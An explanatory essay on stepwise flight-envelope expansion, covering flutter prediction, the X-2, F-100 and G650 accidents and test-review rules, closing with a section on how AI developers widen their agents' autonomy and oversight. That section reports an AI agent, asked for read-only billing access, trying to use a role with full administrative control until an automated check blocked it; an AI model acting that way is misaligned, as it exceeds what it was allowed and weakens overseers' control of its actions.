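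To measure a mode's damping, a crew has to excite the mode, or set it vibrating. A pilot can tap the stick sharply, or the aircraft can carry devices that shake it, such as rotating weights or small moving vanes. Turbulence can also excite modes without pilot input or added devices, but it may not excite every mode strongly enough to measure. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) reviews several decades of these methods and of the techniques for extracting frequency and damping from the recordings.

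The simplest way to read the damping is from the decay after the shaking stops. If one peak of the vibration has height x₀ and the peak n cycles later has height xₙ, the logarithmic decrement is

δ = (1/n) ln(x₀ / xₙ)

and it is related to the damping ratio by

δ = 2πζ / √(1 − ζ²) ≈ 2πζ when ζ is small.

If a vibration's peak shrinks from 1.00 to 0.285 after five cycles, the logarithmic decrement δ is about 0.251 and the damping ratio ζ is about 0.040. A crew can also sweep the shaker through a range of frequencies. A lightly damped mode responds strongly over only a narrow band, so engineers can calculate the damping from the width of the peak in the frequency response.

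The team then plots damping against speed and extends the trend to estimate the speed at which damping would reach zero. The following readings are invented for illustration.

| Speed (knots) | Damping ratio | Size of vibration left after five cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0.052 | 20% |
| 400 | 0.040 | 28% |
| 425 | 0.031 | 38% |

From 350 to 400 knots, damping falls by 0.012, or 0.00024 per knot. A straight line through those two points reaches zero near 567 knots. From 400 to 425 knots, damping falls faster, at 0.00036 per knot. A line through these two points reaches zero near 511 knots, so the extra test point lowers the predicted flutter speed by 56 knots.

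The team keeps pilots below the predicted flutter speed. Under the customary rule, described in NASA Tech Briefs (2016), the envelope ends at either the fastest the engines can take the aircraft or, with a 15% margin for error, the speed at which the damping trend suggests that flutter may be near. If flutter must be at least 15% above the highest permitted speed, the cap is 511 / 1.15, or about 444 knots. The same rule would have allowed 493 knots after only the first two readings.

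Even 444 knots may be too high, because a straight line ignores that damping is falling faster and faster. A curve through all three readings reaches zero near 487 knots and puts the cap at about 424, so the pilot has already flown one knot past it. Small measurement errors also move the cap. If the true damping ratio at 425 knots were 0.029 or 0.033 instead of 0.031, the straight line would reach zero at 491 or 543 knots, and the two caps would be 45 knots apart.

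### A test that went all the way to flutter

Crews normally stay well below the speed at which flutter begins, so they rarely find out how accurately they predicted it. In April 2001, NASA engineers flew a wing with an 18-inch span under an F-15 fighter until the wing fluttered and broke. It weighed 2.66 pounds and contained no metal structure, so they could accept losing it. Lind (2003) used the recordings to compare five ways of predicting the flutter speed in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*.

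Over four flights, the crew flew 21 test points between Mach 0.50 and 0.83. At each point, patches that flex when electricity passes through them shook the wing at frequencies that swept from 5 to 35 cycles a second. The wing fluttered at about 460 knots equivalent airspeed, meaning the pressure of the oncoming air was the same as at 460 knots at sea level.

Four of the methods used flight data alone. One extrapolated damping as described above, but with a curve instead of a straight line, and the others tracked related signs of falling stability. The fifth, the flutterometer, combined flight data with a mathematical model of the wing. At a test point, engineers compared the measured response with the model's and widened the model's range of uncertainty until it included the measurement. They then calculated how much faster the wing could go before any version of the model within that range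 became unstable. This gave a worst-case flutter speed instead of a best estimate.

Lind first made a separate prediction at each Mach number, using the points flown at three heights. The table gives the results for two of the methods, in feet per second.

| Mach number | Damping extrapolation | Flutterometer | Reference flutter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 664 | 652 | 660 |
| 0.60 | 657 | 697 | 705 |
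| 0.65 | none | 741 | 749 |
| 0.70 | 780 | 782 | 791 |
| 0.75 | none | 821 | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 | 852 | 871 |

"None" means that the calculation gave an impossible answer, such as a negative speed. This happened mostly because the data were poor. The curve needed three good readings, but at low Mach numbers the crew had at most two, because the shaking did not always excite the bending mode enough. Only 15 of the 21 test points produced a usable damping value. Another data-only method predicted flutter at 2,867 feet per second at Mach 0.65, nearly four times the reference speed.

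By Mach 0.80, all five predictions lay between 852 and 886. Three of the four data-only methods still gave predictions that were slightly too high, which is the dangerous direction. The flutterometer's predictions were 1 to 2% too low at every Mach number.

Lind then combined the points from different Mach numbers, as a real test programme might, and made a new prediction after each one. The data-only predictions scattered widely below 350 knots, then converged on 460 knots at higher speeds. The flutterometer gave a safe estimate almost at once, but it barely changed after the first point and was no closer to the true value at the end, because this version did not correct its underlying model as data came in.

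The data-only methods did badly at low speed because the damping showed no trend towards instability until the wing was near 350 knots. A team that had to stay 15% below the eventual flutter speed would have stopped at 400 knots, leaving about 50 knots in which to notice the decline and act on it. Engineers expect the two modes' frequencies to draw together before this kind of flutter, but the frequencies gave even less warning, converging, if at all, only very close to 460 knots.

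Lind suggests using the flutterometer first and then relying more on flight data as the aircraft nears the predicted speed. That is sensible, but the table is weaker evidence for the model than it appears. The wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8, so the reference speeds at lower Mach numbers come partly from the model itself. The test also covered just one small wing and stayed below the speed of sound. A model whose errors did not show up at the first test points could have given a limit that looked safe but was not.

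### How long a step can safely be

All of this rests on an assumption about how quickly the margin can shrink. Let m(V) be the margin at speed V, for instance the damping ratio, and let m_min be the smallest margin the team will accept. Suppose the margin can fall by at most L for each knot of extra speed. Then after a step of h knots

m(V + h) ≥ m(V) − L × h

and the margin stays above the minimum as long as

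h ≤ (m(V) − m_min) / L

The permitted step shrinks as the margin does, and it reaches zero at m_min.

In the invented example, suppose the team is at 400 knots with a damping ratio of 0.040 and will not go below 0.020. If it sets L to the rate seen so far, 0.00024 per knot, the formula allows a step of 83 knots, to 483. On the curve through the three readings, damping there would be only about 0.002, and flutter would begin at 487 knots. If L were 0.0005, the allowed step would be 40 knots, and damping at 440 knots would be about 0.025, still above the minimum.

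The first step would be dangerous because 0.00024 comes from points already flown. L has to cover the steepest fall anywhere in the next step, which nobody has measured yet, so the team has to get it from sources such as calculations, wind tunnels or experience with similar aircraft. Flying in steps therefore still depends on theory. Each flight checks the theory at one more point, and the theory is the team's reason for thinking that the next point will be safe.

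Several things reduce the permitted step even when L is known. If the damping reading could be too high by e, the team has to subtract e from the margin. The pilot may overshoot the target speed by a few knots. An aircraft also has many modes, and the relevant margin is the smallest among them, which may belong to a mode the shaker failed to excite. Finally, the condition covers a change in only one variable, so a step that changes speed, height and fuel load together needs a bound on their combined effect.

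If L is unknown, or the margin can jump, no step length is guaranteed to be safe. Extra margin can cover a jump if the team knows its maximum size. If they don't, halving the step only delays the jump to a later flight. Small steps may still help, because a pilot who has just crossed a boundary may have time to slow down, but that depends on what lies beyond it. Some wings go from adequate damping to none within a few knots, so a crew may get no useful reading in between.

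This also explains why teams use such different step sizes in different kinds of test. Within normal limits, the strain in a wing rises almost in proportion to the load, so engineers know L well and can raise the load from 80% to 100% after a review. Near the speed of sound, a small change in speed can move shock waves a long way over the wing and tail, so L is much harder to bound.

### The X-1

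The X-1 flew through that range with very little theory to guide it, because the wind tunnels of the time were unreliable there. Yeager took nine powered flights to get from Mach 0.8, where Bell's pilots had stopped, to Mach 1.06. That averages about 0.03 Mach per flight, or roughly 20 mph at the altitude where he broke the sound barrier.

By the usual account, the main warning sign came at about Mach 0.94, when Yeager pulled back on the X-1's stick and the nose did not rise. A shock wave had made the elevators, the hinged flaps on the tail, almost useless. The designers had also given the pilot a way to tilt the whole horizontal tail. The team tested this as a substitute for the elevators before going faster, and it worked.

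The X-1's speed was raised in steps small enough for Yeager to discover the control problem and return, but nobody could have shown beforehand that they would be. A year earlier the DH.108, which had no horizontal tail, had broken up in the same speed range. The X-1's success is good evidence that its control problems grew gradually, but it is weak evidence that small steps would protect every aircraft approaching Mach 1.

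### The X-15

The physical problem was clearer for the X-15, which was designed for Mach 6. Its engineers knew that air heats up when a fast aircraft brings it nearly to rest, and that the temperature rise grows with the square of the Mach number. The rise at Mach 6 is about 3.3 times the rise at Mach 3.3. They did not know which parts of the aircraft the heat would damage first.

Thompson gives the order in which they found out:

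- at Mach 3.3, heat burned the canopy seal;
- at Mach 5, the nose-gear door gave trouble;
- at Mach 5.2, the first problems appeared with the wing's leading edge and the windshield;
- at Mach 5.5, a small scoop door on the nose gear opened in flight.

The team dealt with the problems one by one. Thompson thought that if the first flight had gone to Mach 6, all of them would probably have happened within seconds of one another, and each would have been worse because the aircraft would have spent longer in the heat. The failures were also mild enough to survive when they first appeared, as a team hopes they will be when a hazard grows smoothly.

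The team expanded the limits in stages. It began raising the altitude and the angle at which the aircraft met the air about halfway through the increase in Mach number, and started to push the limits on air pressure and heating only after reaching the design speed and altitude. Pilots rehearsed flights in a simulator, which was valuable but could mislead them, as it misled Armstrong about the g limiter in 1962. The aircraft eventually reached Mach 6.7 and, on another flight, 354,200 feet.

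Michael Adams, the only pilot killed in the X-15 programme's 199 flights, lost control in 1967. Other pilots had already flown the aircraft faster and higher and returned safely, so stepwise testing had cleared the speed and altitude at which he was flying. But a cleared envelope describes what an aircraft can do when its systems and pilot are working as expected, and later flights inside it can still be unsafe.

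### The X-59

The X-59 programme is a modern example of the cycle. After the first flight, technicians removed the engine, part of the tail and more than 70 panels for inspection. NASA therefore planned to begin the second flight by repeating a condition from the first, to make sure the aircraft still behaved as expected after the maintenance.

The second flight, on 20 March 2026, ended early when a cockpit warning light came on during the climb. It was a false alarm (NASA, 2026). Investigators found that the indicator's instrumentation had been installed incorrectly, and the aircraft flew again six days later. A strict rule about landing when a warning appears will sometimes waste a flight, but little was lost in this case.

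The aircraft then moved outwards quickly, as NASA, NASA and NASA (2026) recorded in successive announcements.

| Date | Speed | Height (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | 230 mph | 12,000 |
| 10 and 14 April 2026 | Mach 0.8 to 0.95 | 43,000 |
| 5 June 2026 | Mach 1.1 | 43,400 |
| 12 June 2026 | Mach 1.4 | 55,000 |

It made 16 flights before it first went supersonic, and in late May the team reviewed its progress before starting the supersonic tests, according to NASA. The step from Mach 1.1 to 1.4 then took a week and was twice as large as the step from 0.95 to 1.1. The larger step is consistent with the step-length condition, since the airflow usually changes less abruptly once the whole aircraft is supersonic, but NASA's announcements do not give the calculations behind the choice.

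NASA (2026) describes much of the work after the aircraft reached its target as checking it throughout its range, including the "low and slow" end. By the 25th flight, on 21 August, the team was using what it calls a real-time digital twin to compare incoming flight data with simulated predictions. Controllability, structural loads and the stability margin had matched the predictions closely, but the team had still needed to adjust the control software and stop the systems from treating minor alerts as caution warnings.

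In late September the X-59 reached Mach 1.53 during a week of six flights, which brought its total to 38. The team then planned about three weeks of maintenance and a systems review before flying again (RTTNews, *Quiet Supersonic Aircraft X-59 Hits A New Top Speed*, 2026). By the end of October the aircraft had flown more than 40 times (AIN, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*, 2026). By a month later, NASA had taken ownership of it from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, which would continue to support the flight tests as the programme moved towards measuring the aircraft's sound (Ryan, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*, 2026).

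## Fatal accidents in staged test programmes, and the reviews meant to prevent them

Even a test team that flies in small steps and measures carefully can crash if nobody stops when a result looks wrong, as Thompson's team learned with the M2-F2. Test organisations therefore use written plans, outside reviews and rules about when to halt. People died in the F-100 fighter in 1954, the X-2 rocket aircraft in 1956 and the Gulfstream G650 business jet in 2011 because some of these safeguards were missing or did not work.

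### Approving a test

The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017) covers what a manufacturer should have in place before it starts flying. The committee, whose members come from three professional societies of test pilots and aerospace engineers, wrote this voluntary guidance because American accident investigators asked for it after the G650 crash.

The committee wants a flight-test engineer and a test pilot to write the test plan together. The plan then has to pass technical and safety reviews, and the company should state in writing who approves what.

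A hazard analysis goes with the plan. For each test, the team lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each event would be, and decides how to prevent it and how the crew should respond if it happens. For a take-off with one engine idling, Gulfstream's team listed the danger of leaving the runway or accidentally touching the ground, and it barred the test in crosswinds above 5 knots. The committee asks people from several disciplines to do this work, and it warns against skimping on it for tests that look routine. Teams can also search a NASA-sponsored database of hazards found in similar tests, but they may still miss a hazard and so take no precautions against it.

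For tests of elevated risk, the committee recommends that a board of experienced senior people, instead of the project team, make the final decision on accepting the risk that remains after precautions. It also recommends an independent safety officer who reports to top management and can stop testing. The board and the officer are outside the project but inside the company, so they may feel the same pressure as the project team to finish on time.

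Some manufacturers include outsiders in their reviews. In one European firm's procedure, published by the Flight Test Safety Committee, a group of five reviews a data file after every flight that widens the envelope. Three members work for the company, and the other two are a pilot and an engineer from the air force's flight-test centre. If the group is satisfied, its chairman recommends the next step to the director of flight test, who releases it. Flights within limits already cleared don't need the group's review unless something unexpected happens.

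### Stopping a test

Engineers who watch a flight's readings from the ground can call off a test point. *Test Point Flow*, a set of notes for test teams, splits each point into setup, procedure and recovery. The control room clears the manoeuvre only after the crew reports that the aircraft is at the planned conditions. The notes hypothesise that errors often come from confusion over where one phase ends and the next begins.

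The committee recommends that teams agree beforehand on the exact words for stopping and on who may use them. On some tests "abort" ends the test point, but "terminate" could set off a device that ends the flight. Anyone on the team who doubts the safety margin has a duty to call an abort, and managers must not punish a call that turns out to be unnecessary.

After an abort, the crew may be ready for another test point within minutes, but whether the programme should continue after a surprise is a separate decision. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the G650 crash, *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), includes two military rules for stopping after an unexpected result. Under the Naval Test Pilot School's manual, "evaluation stops until the results are analyzed and explained". The Air Force Flight Test Center puts the affected test points on hold until the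 team has a plan of action. The Navy's rule is stricter because the team must explain the result, not just plan how to continue.

The committee also distinguishes between planned and unplanned reviews. Planned reviews resemble the "stop and consider" points that Hashii and Thompson mention. After an anomalous event, the safety review board itself should meet again. The board approved the plan on certain assumptions, and the event may have shown that one of them is wrong.

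### The F-100 and inertia coupling

In the 1950s, the US Air Force spread its reviews over eight phases of testing, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center History Office. First the manufacturer showed that a prototype was airworthy. Then Air Force test pilots at Edwards flew it briefly and judged whether it met the contract and was worth producing. They did not thoroughly evaluate performance and stability until the fourth phase, when they tested the first aircraft from the production line. The second phase was therefore the Air Force's main chance to object before production began.

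The F-100 was the first American fighter able to pass Mach 1 in level flight. In the usual account, Pete Everest, a leading Edwards test pilot, evaluated it in 1953 and advised against production until the manufacturer, North American Aviation, had improved it. Operational pilots liked the aircraft, and the Air Force ordered it. By the time crashes had destroyed four aircraft and killed two pilots, the factory had built more than 70.

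The cause was inertia coupling, the loss of control that Walker survived in the X-3. An aircraft with most of its weight along the body rolls easily but is much harder to yaw (swing its nose sideways). According to *Coupling Dynamics in Aircraft* (Day, 1997), the F-100A's moment of inertia, or resistance to being rotated, was 5.9 times as large in yaw as in roll. For the X-3, the ratio was 15.9.

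A long rod with a weight at each end flies like an arrow, spinning as it goes. If it points exactly along its path, it spins smoothly. If it is tilted by a few degrees, its ends move in circles, and the centrifugal effect pulls them outwards and increases the tilt. Tail fins push the rod back into line, but their push does not increase with spin, while the outward pull grows with the square of the spin rate. Above a certain rate, the pull is stronger and the rod swings broadside to the air.

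That critical roll rate is close to the natural frequency at which the nose would swing back and forth after a disturbance:

p_crit ≈ √(N / I)

Here N is the strength with which the tail straightens the aircraft, and I is the moment of inertia in yaw. Pitching has a similar frequency, and the lower of the two sets the limit. If N falls to a quarter, the pilot can roll only half as fast before losing control. The tilt increases as the roll rate nears the limit, which gives some warning, but in a hard roll the pilot may have only a moment to notice it.

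Engineers could have known about the danger from a 1948 technical note in which William Phillips of NACA described it and suggested remedies. According to Day, the note became a best seller in the aircraft industry only after aircraft had begun to go out of control. NACA engineers then flew an F-100A with three different vertical tails and found one that made it resistant enough to going out of control. A tail that straightens the aircraft more strongly raises N and therefore the safe roll rate.

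According to the foreword to Day's book, two F-100As were lost during flight testing, so the figure of four may include aircraft that crashed in other flying. It is also unclear whether Everest had inertia coupling in mind or only thought the aircraft handled badly, though an evaluator can be right to ask for a delay without knowing exactly what will go wrong.

The Air Force had some reason for its decision, since most prototypes had faults and the third phase existed so that the manufacturer could fix them. Nobody seems to have counted how often commanders ignored similar advice and no one was hurt. But the disagreement was about stability, which the Edwards pilots were better trained to judge than the pilots who liked the F-100 as a fighter. Because of the order, the factory was also already producing the aircraft in quantity when the fault appeared, so every one of them needed a new tail.

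### The X-2

Everest was also the main pilot of the X-2, a swept-wing rocket aircraft that Bell built to study heating, stability and control at very high speeds. A B-50 bomber carried it to about 30,000 feet and dropped it. The X-2's engine burned for a little over two minutes, and then the pilot glided to the lake bed. The top speeds below come from NASA's *Bell X-2 Starbuster* (2003).

| Date | Pilot | Top speed |
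|---|---|---|
| 18 November 1955 | Everest | Mach 0.95 |
| 25 April 1956 | Everest | Mach 1.40 |
| May 1956, after three flights | Everest | Mach 2.53 |
| 23 July 1956 | Everest | Mach 2.87 |
| 27 September 1956 | Milburn Apt | Mach 3.2 |

Apt's increase of 0.33 over the previous record was no bigger than Everest's of 0.34. Judged by speed alone, he took an ordinary step.

The engineers had good reason to worry about speeds near Mach 3. By some accounts, Everest had found the controls only marginally effective at his highest speed. Richard Day, NACA's project engineer for the X-2, who later wrote a book on coupling, had programmed a simulator for the aircraft. He combined data from the latest flight with an estimate of how much stability the aircraft would lose at the next speed, so that pilots could practise the next flight on the ground. By his account, this was the first simulator test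 pilots could use in this way.

At Mach 3 on the simulator, a pilot who tried to bank found that the wings stayed level or rolled the other way. The ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings that normally roll an aircraft, also pushed the nose sideways. Air then struck the wings at an angle and rolled the aircraft against the pilot's command. The rudder might have countered this, but Bell had designed it to be locked at supersonic speeds. The engineers followed the problem with a single ratio:

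R = (N_β × L_δ) / (N_δ × L_β)

In the numerator of R, N_β is how strongly the tail straightens the nose, and L_δ is how strongly the ailerons roll the aircraft. In the denominator, N_δ is how strongly the ailerons push the nose the wrong way, and L_β is how strongly sideways airflow rolls the aircraft. Once the nose has settled at its new angle, the pilot gets the ailerons' normal effect multiplied by (1 − 1/R), which is two-thirds at R = 3 and one-sixth at R = 1.2. When R is below 1, the aircraft rolls in the opposite direction, and the pilot's attempts to correct a roll make it worse.

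R fell as the X-2 flew faster, and it fell further when the pilot raised the nose to turn. So a pilot could fly safely at Mach 3 in a nearly straight line but not in a normal turn. NACA's engineers told the pilots to keep the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) low until they had slowed to Mach 2.4. Everest slowed to Mach 2.2 before he turned for home on his record flight.

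Mach 2.4 was also the highest speed at which pilots had measured the X-2's stability in flight. They did this by making short, practised movements of the controls, and Day reports that nobody made them above that speed. Everest had flown the aircraft to Mach 2.87, but between those two speeds the engineers had only wind-tunnel data and theory to predict its stability.

The programme was also running out of time, because the Air Force had agreed to hand the X-2 over to NACA, which wanted it for research. According to NASA's *50th Anniversary of Two Historic X-2 Milestones Celebrated* (2006), the Air Force delayed the transfer in the hope of reaching Mach 3 and won a two-month extension to qualify another pilot. NASA's earlier fact sheet puts the original handover in mid-September. Day recalls a June agreement to deliver the aircraft by 1 October, with one flight left to reach Mach 3. If he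 is right, Apt's flight, four days before that date, was the Air Force's last chance. If the extension ran for two months from mid-September, Apt could have had several more flights, and the hurry is harder to explain.

Everest had by then moved to another post. Apt was a test pilot with 3,505 flying hours and an engineering degree. He had flown many roll-coupling tests in the F-100A and had practised on the X-2 simulator, but he had never flown a rocket aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Last Flight of the X-2* (1957), Edwards no longer started new pilots with a glide because it considered gliding the easiest part of the flight.

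Apt's commander, Brigadier General Holtoner, considered giving him a speed limit but decided against it. His staff put the chance of a perfect first flight at one in a thousand, and Holtoner wanted Apt to have one less instrument to watch. This reasoning fits poorly with an extension that the Air Force had sought in the hope of reaching Mach 3, unless Holtoner expected Apt to reach that speed on a later flight. Apt's orders were to stay within the "envelope of knowledge", which mainly meant avoiding forces that the X-2 had not already been subjected to. Holtoner later said he regretted not setting a speed limit.

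Apt flew an almost perfect profile. The engine also burned longer than predicted, by 15 seconds according to Day, leaving him at Mach 3.2 and farther from the lake bed than planned. If he flew straight until he slowed to Mach 2.4, he would be even farther away and might not be able to glide back. He started to turn within seconds, while still above Mach 3.

The trouble built up slowly over about 17 seconds, as the X-2 kept rolling left even after Apt applied right aileron. When the roll rate reached 1.35 radians (about 77 degrees) per second, inertia coupling set in, and within a second the aircraft was in a violent supersonic spin. Apt separated the nose section, which was designed as an escape capsule, but he still had to climb out and use his own parachute, and he ran out of time.

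The film from the X-2's recorders showed that the simulator had been right. To Day, the traces looked just like those from Apt's practice runs. Day thought Apt might have turned because he distrusted the simulator, as most of the pilots did, or because he feared he would not reach the lake. In the simulator, pilots had practised recovering by pushing the nose down to near zero g. Apt had to recognise the problem and do this during his first rocket flight, after 17 seconds in which the natural correction made things worse.

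The Air Force, NACA and Bell had all reviewed and agreed on the flight plan, but they set no firm limit based on the prediction. A maximum speed, or an instruction to shut down the engine early enough to slow down and still glide home, would have kept Apt from having to choose between two dangers. Smaller steps in speed would have helped only if pilots had also tested turns at each speed, and even then the last safe turn might have given little warning that the next would be unsafe.

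### The Gulfstream G650

Gulfstream had much more of the modern system in place in 2011. About 30 people had attended the safety review board for the G650's take-off tests in October 2010. The crew had hazard analyses and test cards, and engineers watched live readings from a trailer at the airport in Roswell, New Mexico. The company also had two warnings from its own flights.

The tests concerned the distance the aircraft needed to take off, which Gulfstream had promised would be 6,000 feet. To achieve that after an engine failure, the aircraft had to climb through 35 feet at or below a target speed, but it was consistently too fast. The NTSB found that a mistaken assumption had made the target speeds too low to achieve. Gulfstream's staff did not find the mistake and instead tried to meet the targets by changing how the pilot raised the nose.

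Raising the nose sooner brings a wing closer to a stall, and a wing stalls at a lower angle of attack near the ground than higher up. Gulfstream had underestimated that difference. The angles below are for the wing-flap setting used on the fatal flight.

| Angle of attack | Degrees |
|---|---|
| Predicted stall high above the ground | 14.7 |
| Predicted stall near the runway | 13.1 |
| Setting of the stall warning | 12.3 |
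| Actual stall near the runway | 11.2 |

The warning shook the pilot's control column. The team believed it would go off 0.8 degrees before a stall, but the wing would actually stall 1.1 degrees before the warning. Engineers had raised the setting from 11.6 degrees a few weeks earlier because the shaking kept interrupting tests. Even the old setting would have been too high, but the change cut the margin they thought they had by almost half. Those who agreed to keep the new setting did so at a meeting on 24 March 2011 that was not a session of the safety review board.

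On 16 November 2010, a pilot raised the nose 3 degrees too far during a take-off test, and the aircraft suddenly rolled 8 degrees to the right. The other pilot pushed the nose down and they recovered. The crew repeated the test immediately. The team blamed the pilot's handling and decided that pilots should practise with easier manoeuvres before the riskiest ones. When the pilot later presented the data to colleagues, nobody considered that the wing might have stalled below the predicted angle.

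On 14 March 2011, with one engine idling, another pilot raised the nose too far and the aircraft again rolled 8 degrees to the right. The pilots attributed the roll to a stall, and the lead flight-test engineer also feared one. But the angle of attack had reached only about 11.5 degrees, and the team had predicted that the wing would not stall below 13. The engineer and a senior pilot therefore ruled out a stall and blamed the roll on sideways movement of the aircraft, made worse because the yaw damper, a stabilising system, was switched off.

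Gulfstream dismissed evidence that its predicted stall angle was wrong because the evidence conflicted with the prediction. It then paused take-off tests with one engine idling until the yaw damper was available again, and resumed them on 2 April without correcting the prediction. The NTSB found that data from the two earlier rolls were enough to work out the true stall angle.

On 2 April, the crew made 11 take-offs, each 4 to 12 knots above the target speed. The pilot was supposed to raise the nose to 9 degrees and pause before raising it further. Shorter pauses brought the speed closer to the target, so the pauses became shorter over the morning. The lead engineer had told the team to abandon a take-off if the nose reached 11 degrees early on, but he had not said exactly how long that limit applied, and the crew mentioned the limit only once all morning. On the tenth take-off, the nose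 passed 11 degrees half a second after the aircraft left the ground. A brief pause probably prevented a stall, but nobody treated the take-off as a near miss.

On the twelfth take-off, the pilot did not pause. The right wing stalled at 11.2 degrees. The stall warning came 1.7 seconds later, about half a second before the wingtip hit the runway. The aircraft slid off the runway, struck a concrete structure and caught fire. The impact was survivable, but both pilots and both flight-test engineers died of smoke inhalation and burns.

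The people in the trailer had the readings, but they were mainly checking speed and test conditions. They even radioed that the nose was "a little high" on the tenth take-off. The hazard analysis rated these take-offs as high-risk but did not list a stall near the ground or a sudden roll. Neither was added after the two rolls, but Gulfstream added the stall after the crash.

Gulfstream had responded well to a similar event on an earlier jet, the GIV, when a crew scraped a wingtip on the runway in a sudden roll during testing. Its engineers analysed the event and found that the wing had stalled at an angle of attack 2 degrees lower near the ground than it would have higher up. The company's chief test pilot told investigators that Gulfstream may have taken that event more seriously because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, was taking part in the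 flight. The G650's two rolls, by contrast, happened in Gulfstream's own development flying and did no damage. The pilot's explanation is only an opinion, but it suggests that an outsider's presence can change how seriously a company treats a warning.

The deadline probably mattered too. Gulfstream wanted FAA certification by the third quarter of 2011. The NTSB concluded that schedule pressure, together with weak technical oversight and safety management, made staff reluctant to question assumptions or point out strange behaviour by the aircraft. It said these factors "likely contributed" to the errors. That caution is reasonable, because nobody can show that the same engineers would have found the stall with more time. AIN (2012) quoted the NTSB's chairman, Deborah Hersman, as saying, "Deadlines are essential motivators, but safety must always trump schedule." Gulfstream accepted full responsibility.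 It suspended the take-off tests until the end of 2011 and received certification in September 2012, about a year later than planned.

### When a small step can protect a crew

No single rule would have prevented all of these deaths. Under the Navy's rule, Gulfstream would have stopped after the first unexplained roll, but only if its staff had accepted that the roll was unexplained, and both times they thought they had an explanation. A rule like this therefore needs someone to check the explanation, preferably someone who did not make the original prediction.

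The same rule would not have stopped Apt's flight, because the X-2 had not yet done anything its engineers could not explain. They had foreseen the danger and needed to set a limit in advance. Everest objected to the F-100 in time, but he could only advise, and the people who could delay production chose not to.

Small steps protect a crew only if there is a warning sign before the danger becomes deadly, someone understands it, and that person can stop the next flight. Otherwise, safe flights can make a team more confident as it moves closer to the limit, as happened at Roswell while the pauses grew shorter.

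## How AI developers widen their agents' autonomy on their own work

Over a single morning at Roswell, Gulfstream's crew let the pause during take-off get shorter and shorter without a new safety review. People who work with AI agents can similarly widen an agent's limits by approving a little more each week without looking closely. Other limits change only when the agent's developer changes them. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, have both published details of how this works among their own staff.

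### The limits a developer can widen

An agent's autonomy has at least five parts, and a company can change each one separately:

- how long the agent works before a person looks at the result;
- its permissions, meaning the actions it may take without asking;
- its access, meaning the files, tools, passwords and network connections it can reach;
- how many agents run at the same time;
- how much of their output a person reads.

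Changes in these parts multiply one another. Let N be the number of agents, a the actions each one takes per hour, T the hours each one works in a day, and r the share of actions that a person checks. The number of actions per day that nobody checks is

U = N × a × T × (1 − r)

In a hypothetical example, two agents each take 40 actions in a one-hour day, and 90% of the actions are checked, which leaves 8 unchecked. If ten agents work for four hours at the same hourly rate and half of their actions are checked, 800 are left unchecked. The total grows a hundredfold because the number of agents and the unchecked share each grow fivefold and the hours grow fourfold.

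Permissions and access determine how much damage one unchecked action can do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article about the company's coding agent, reports that an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked the action. With that role, a later mistake could have affected anything in the account.

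Flight testers have the same problem with speed, height and load, so the X-15 team staggered the increases. AI developers have been less orderly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that staff copied short pieces of code out of chatbots until 2025, when agents began to write and edit files. Agents now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. This latest step lengthened tasks, widened permissions and increased the number of agents all at once. If the error rate then rose, it would be hard to tell which of the three was responsible.

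### How much of their own work developers hand to agents

Nearly all the public figures come from companies reporting on themselves. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, outsiders learn about the subject almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. The following figures are Anthropic's own.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
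| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Share of code that Claude wrote | over 80% (May 2026) | over 90% (September 2026) |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times (April to June 2026) | over 45 times (July to September 2026) |

The later figures for code come from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, as summarised in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter is probably exaggerated, because the first number is for the typical engineer and the second is an average, which a few very heavy users can pull up. Anthropic also warns that counting lines of code measures quantity and overstates the gain in productivity.

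Anthropic rated AI's role in its own AI R&D on a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level called "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes the company's statement that Claude is not "operating fully autonomously for any measured subset" of that work.

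The AL scale describes who does the work but not how closely the supervisor checks it. The supervisor of an AL4 task could be what Feng and colleagues' scale calls an approver, whom the agent consults before each risky step, or an observer, who reads the logs the next day. The ratings are also uncertain. Anthropic drew them from internal records such as workplace chat messages, and it acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to judge AI's work, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes.

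Anthropic also let METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, spend 11 weeks examining some internal data and interviewing staff. METR concluded that people remained in control and that AI had contributed mostly as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It also estimated that scores on capability tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

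Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, though he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks.

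The speed-up comes from models that customers don't have. METR learned of three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR has warned that people are poor at answering such questions accurately.

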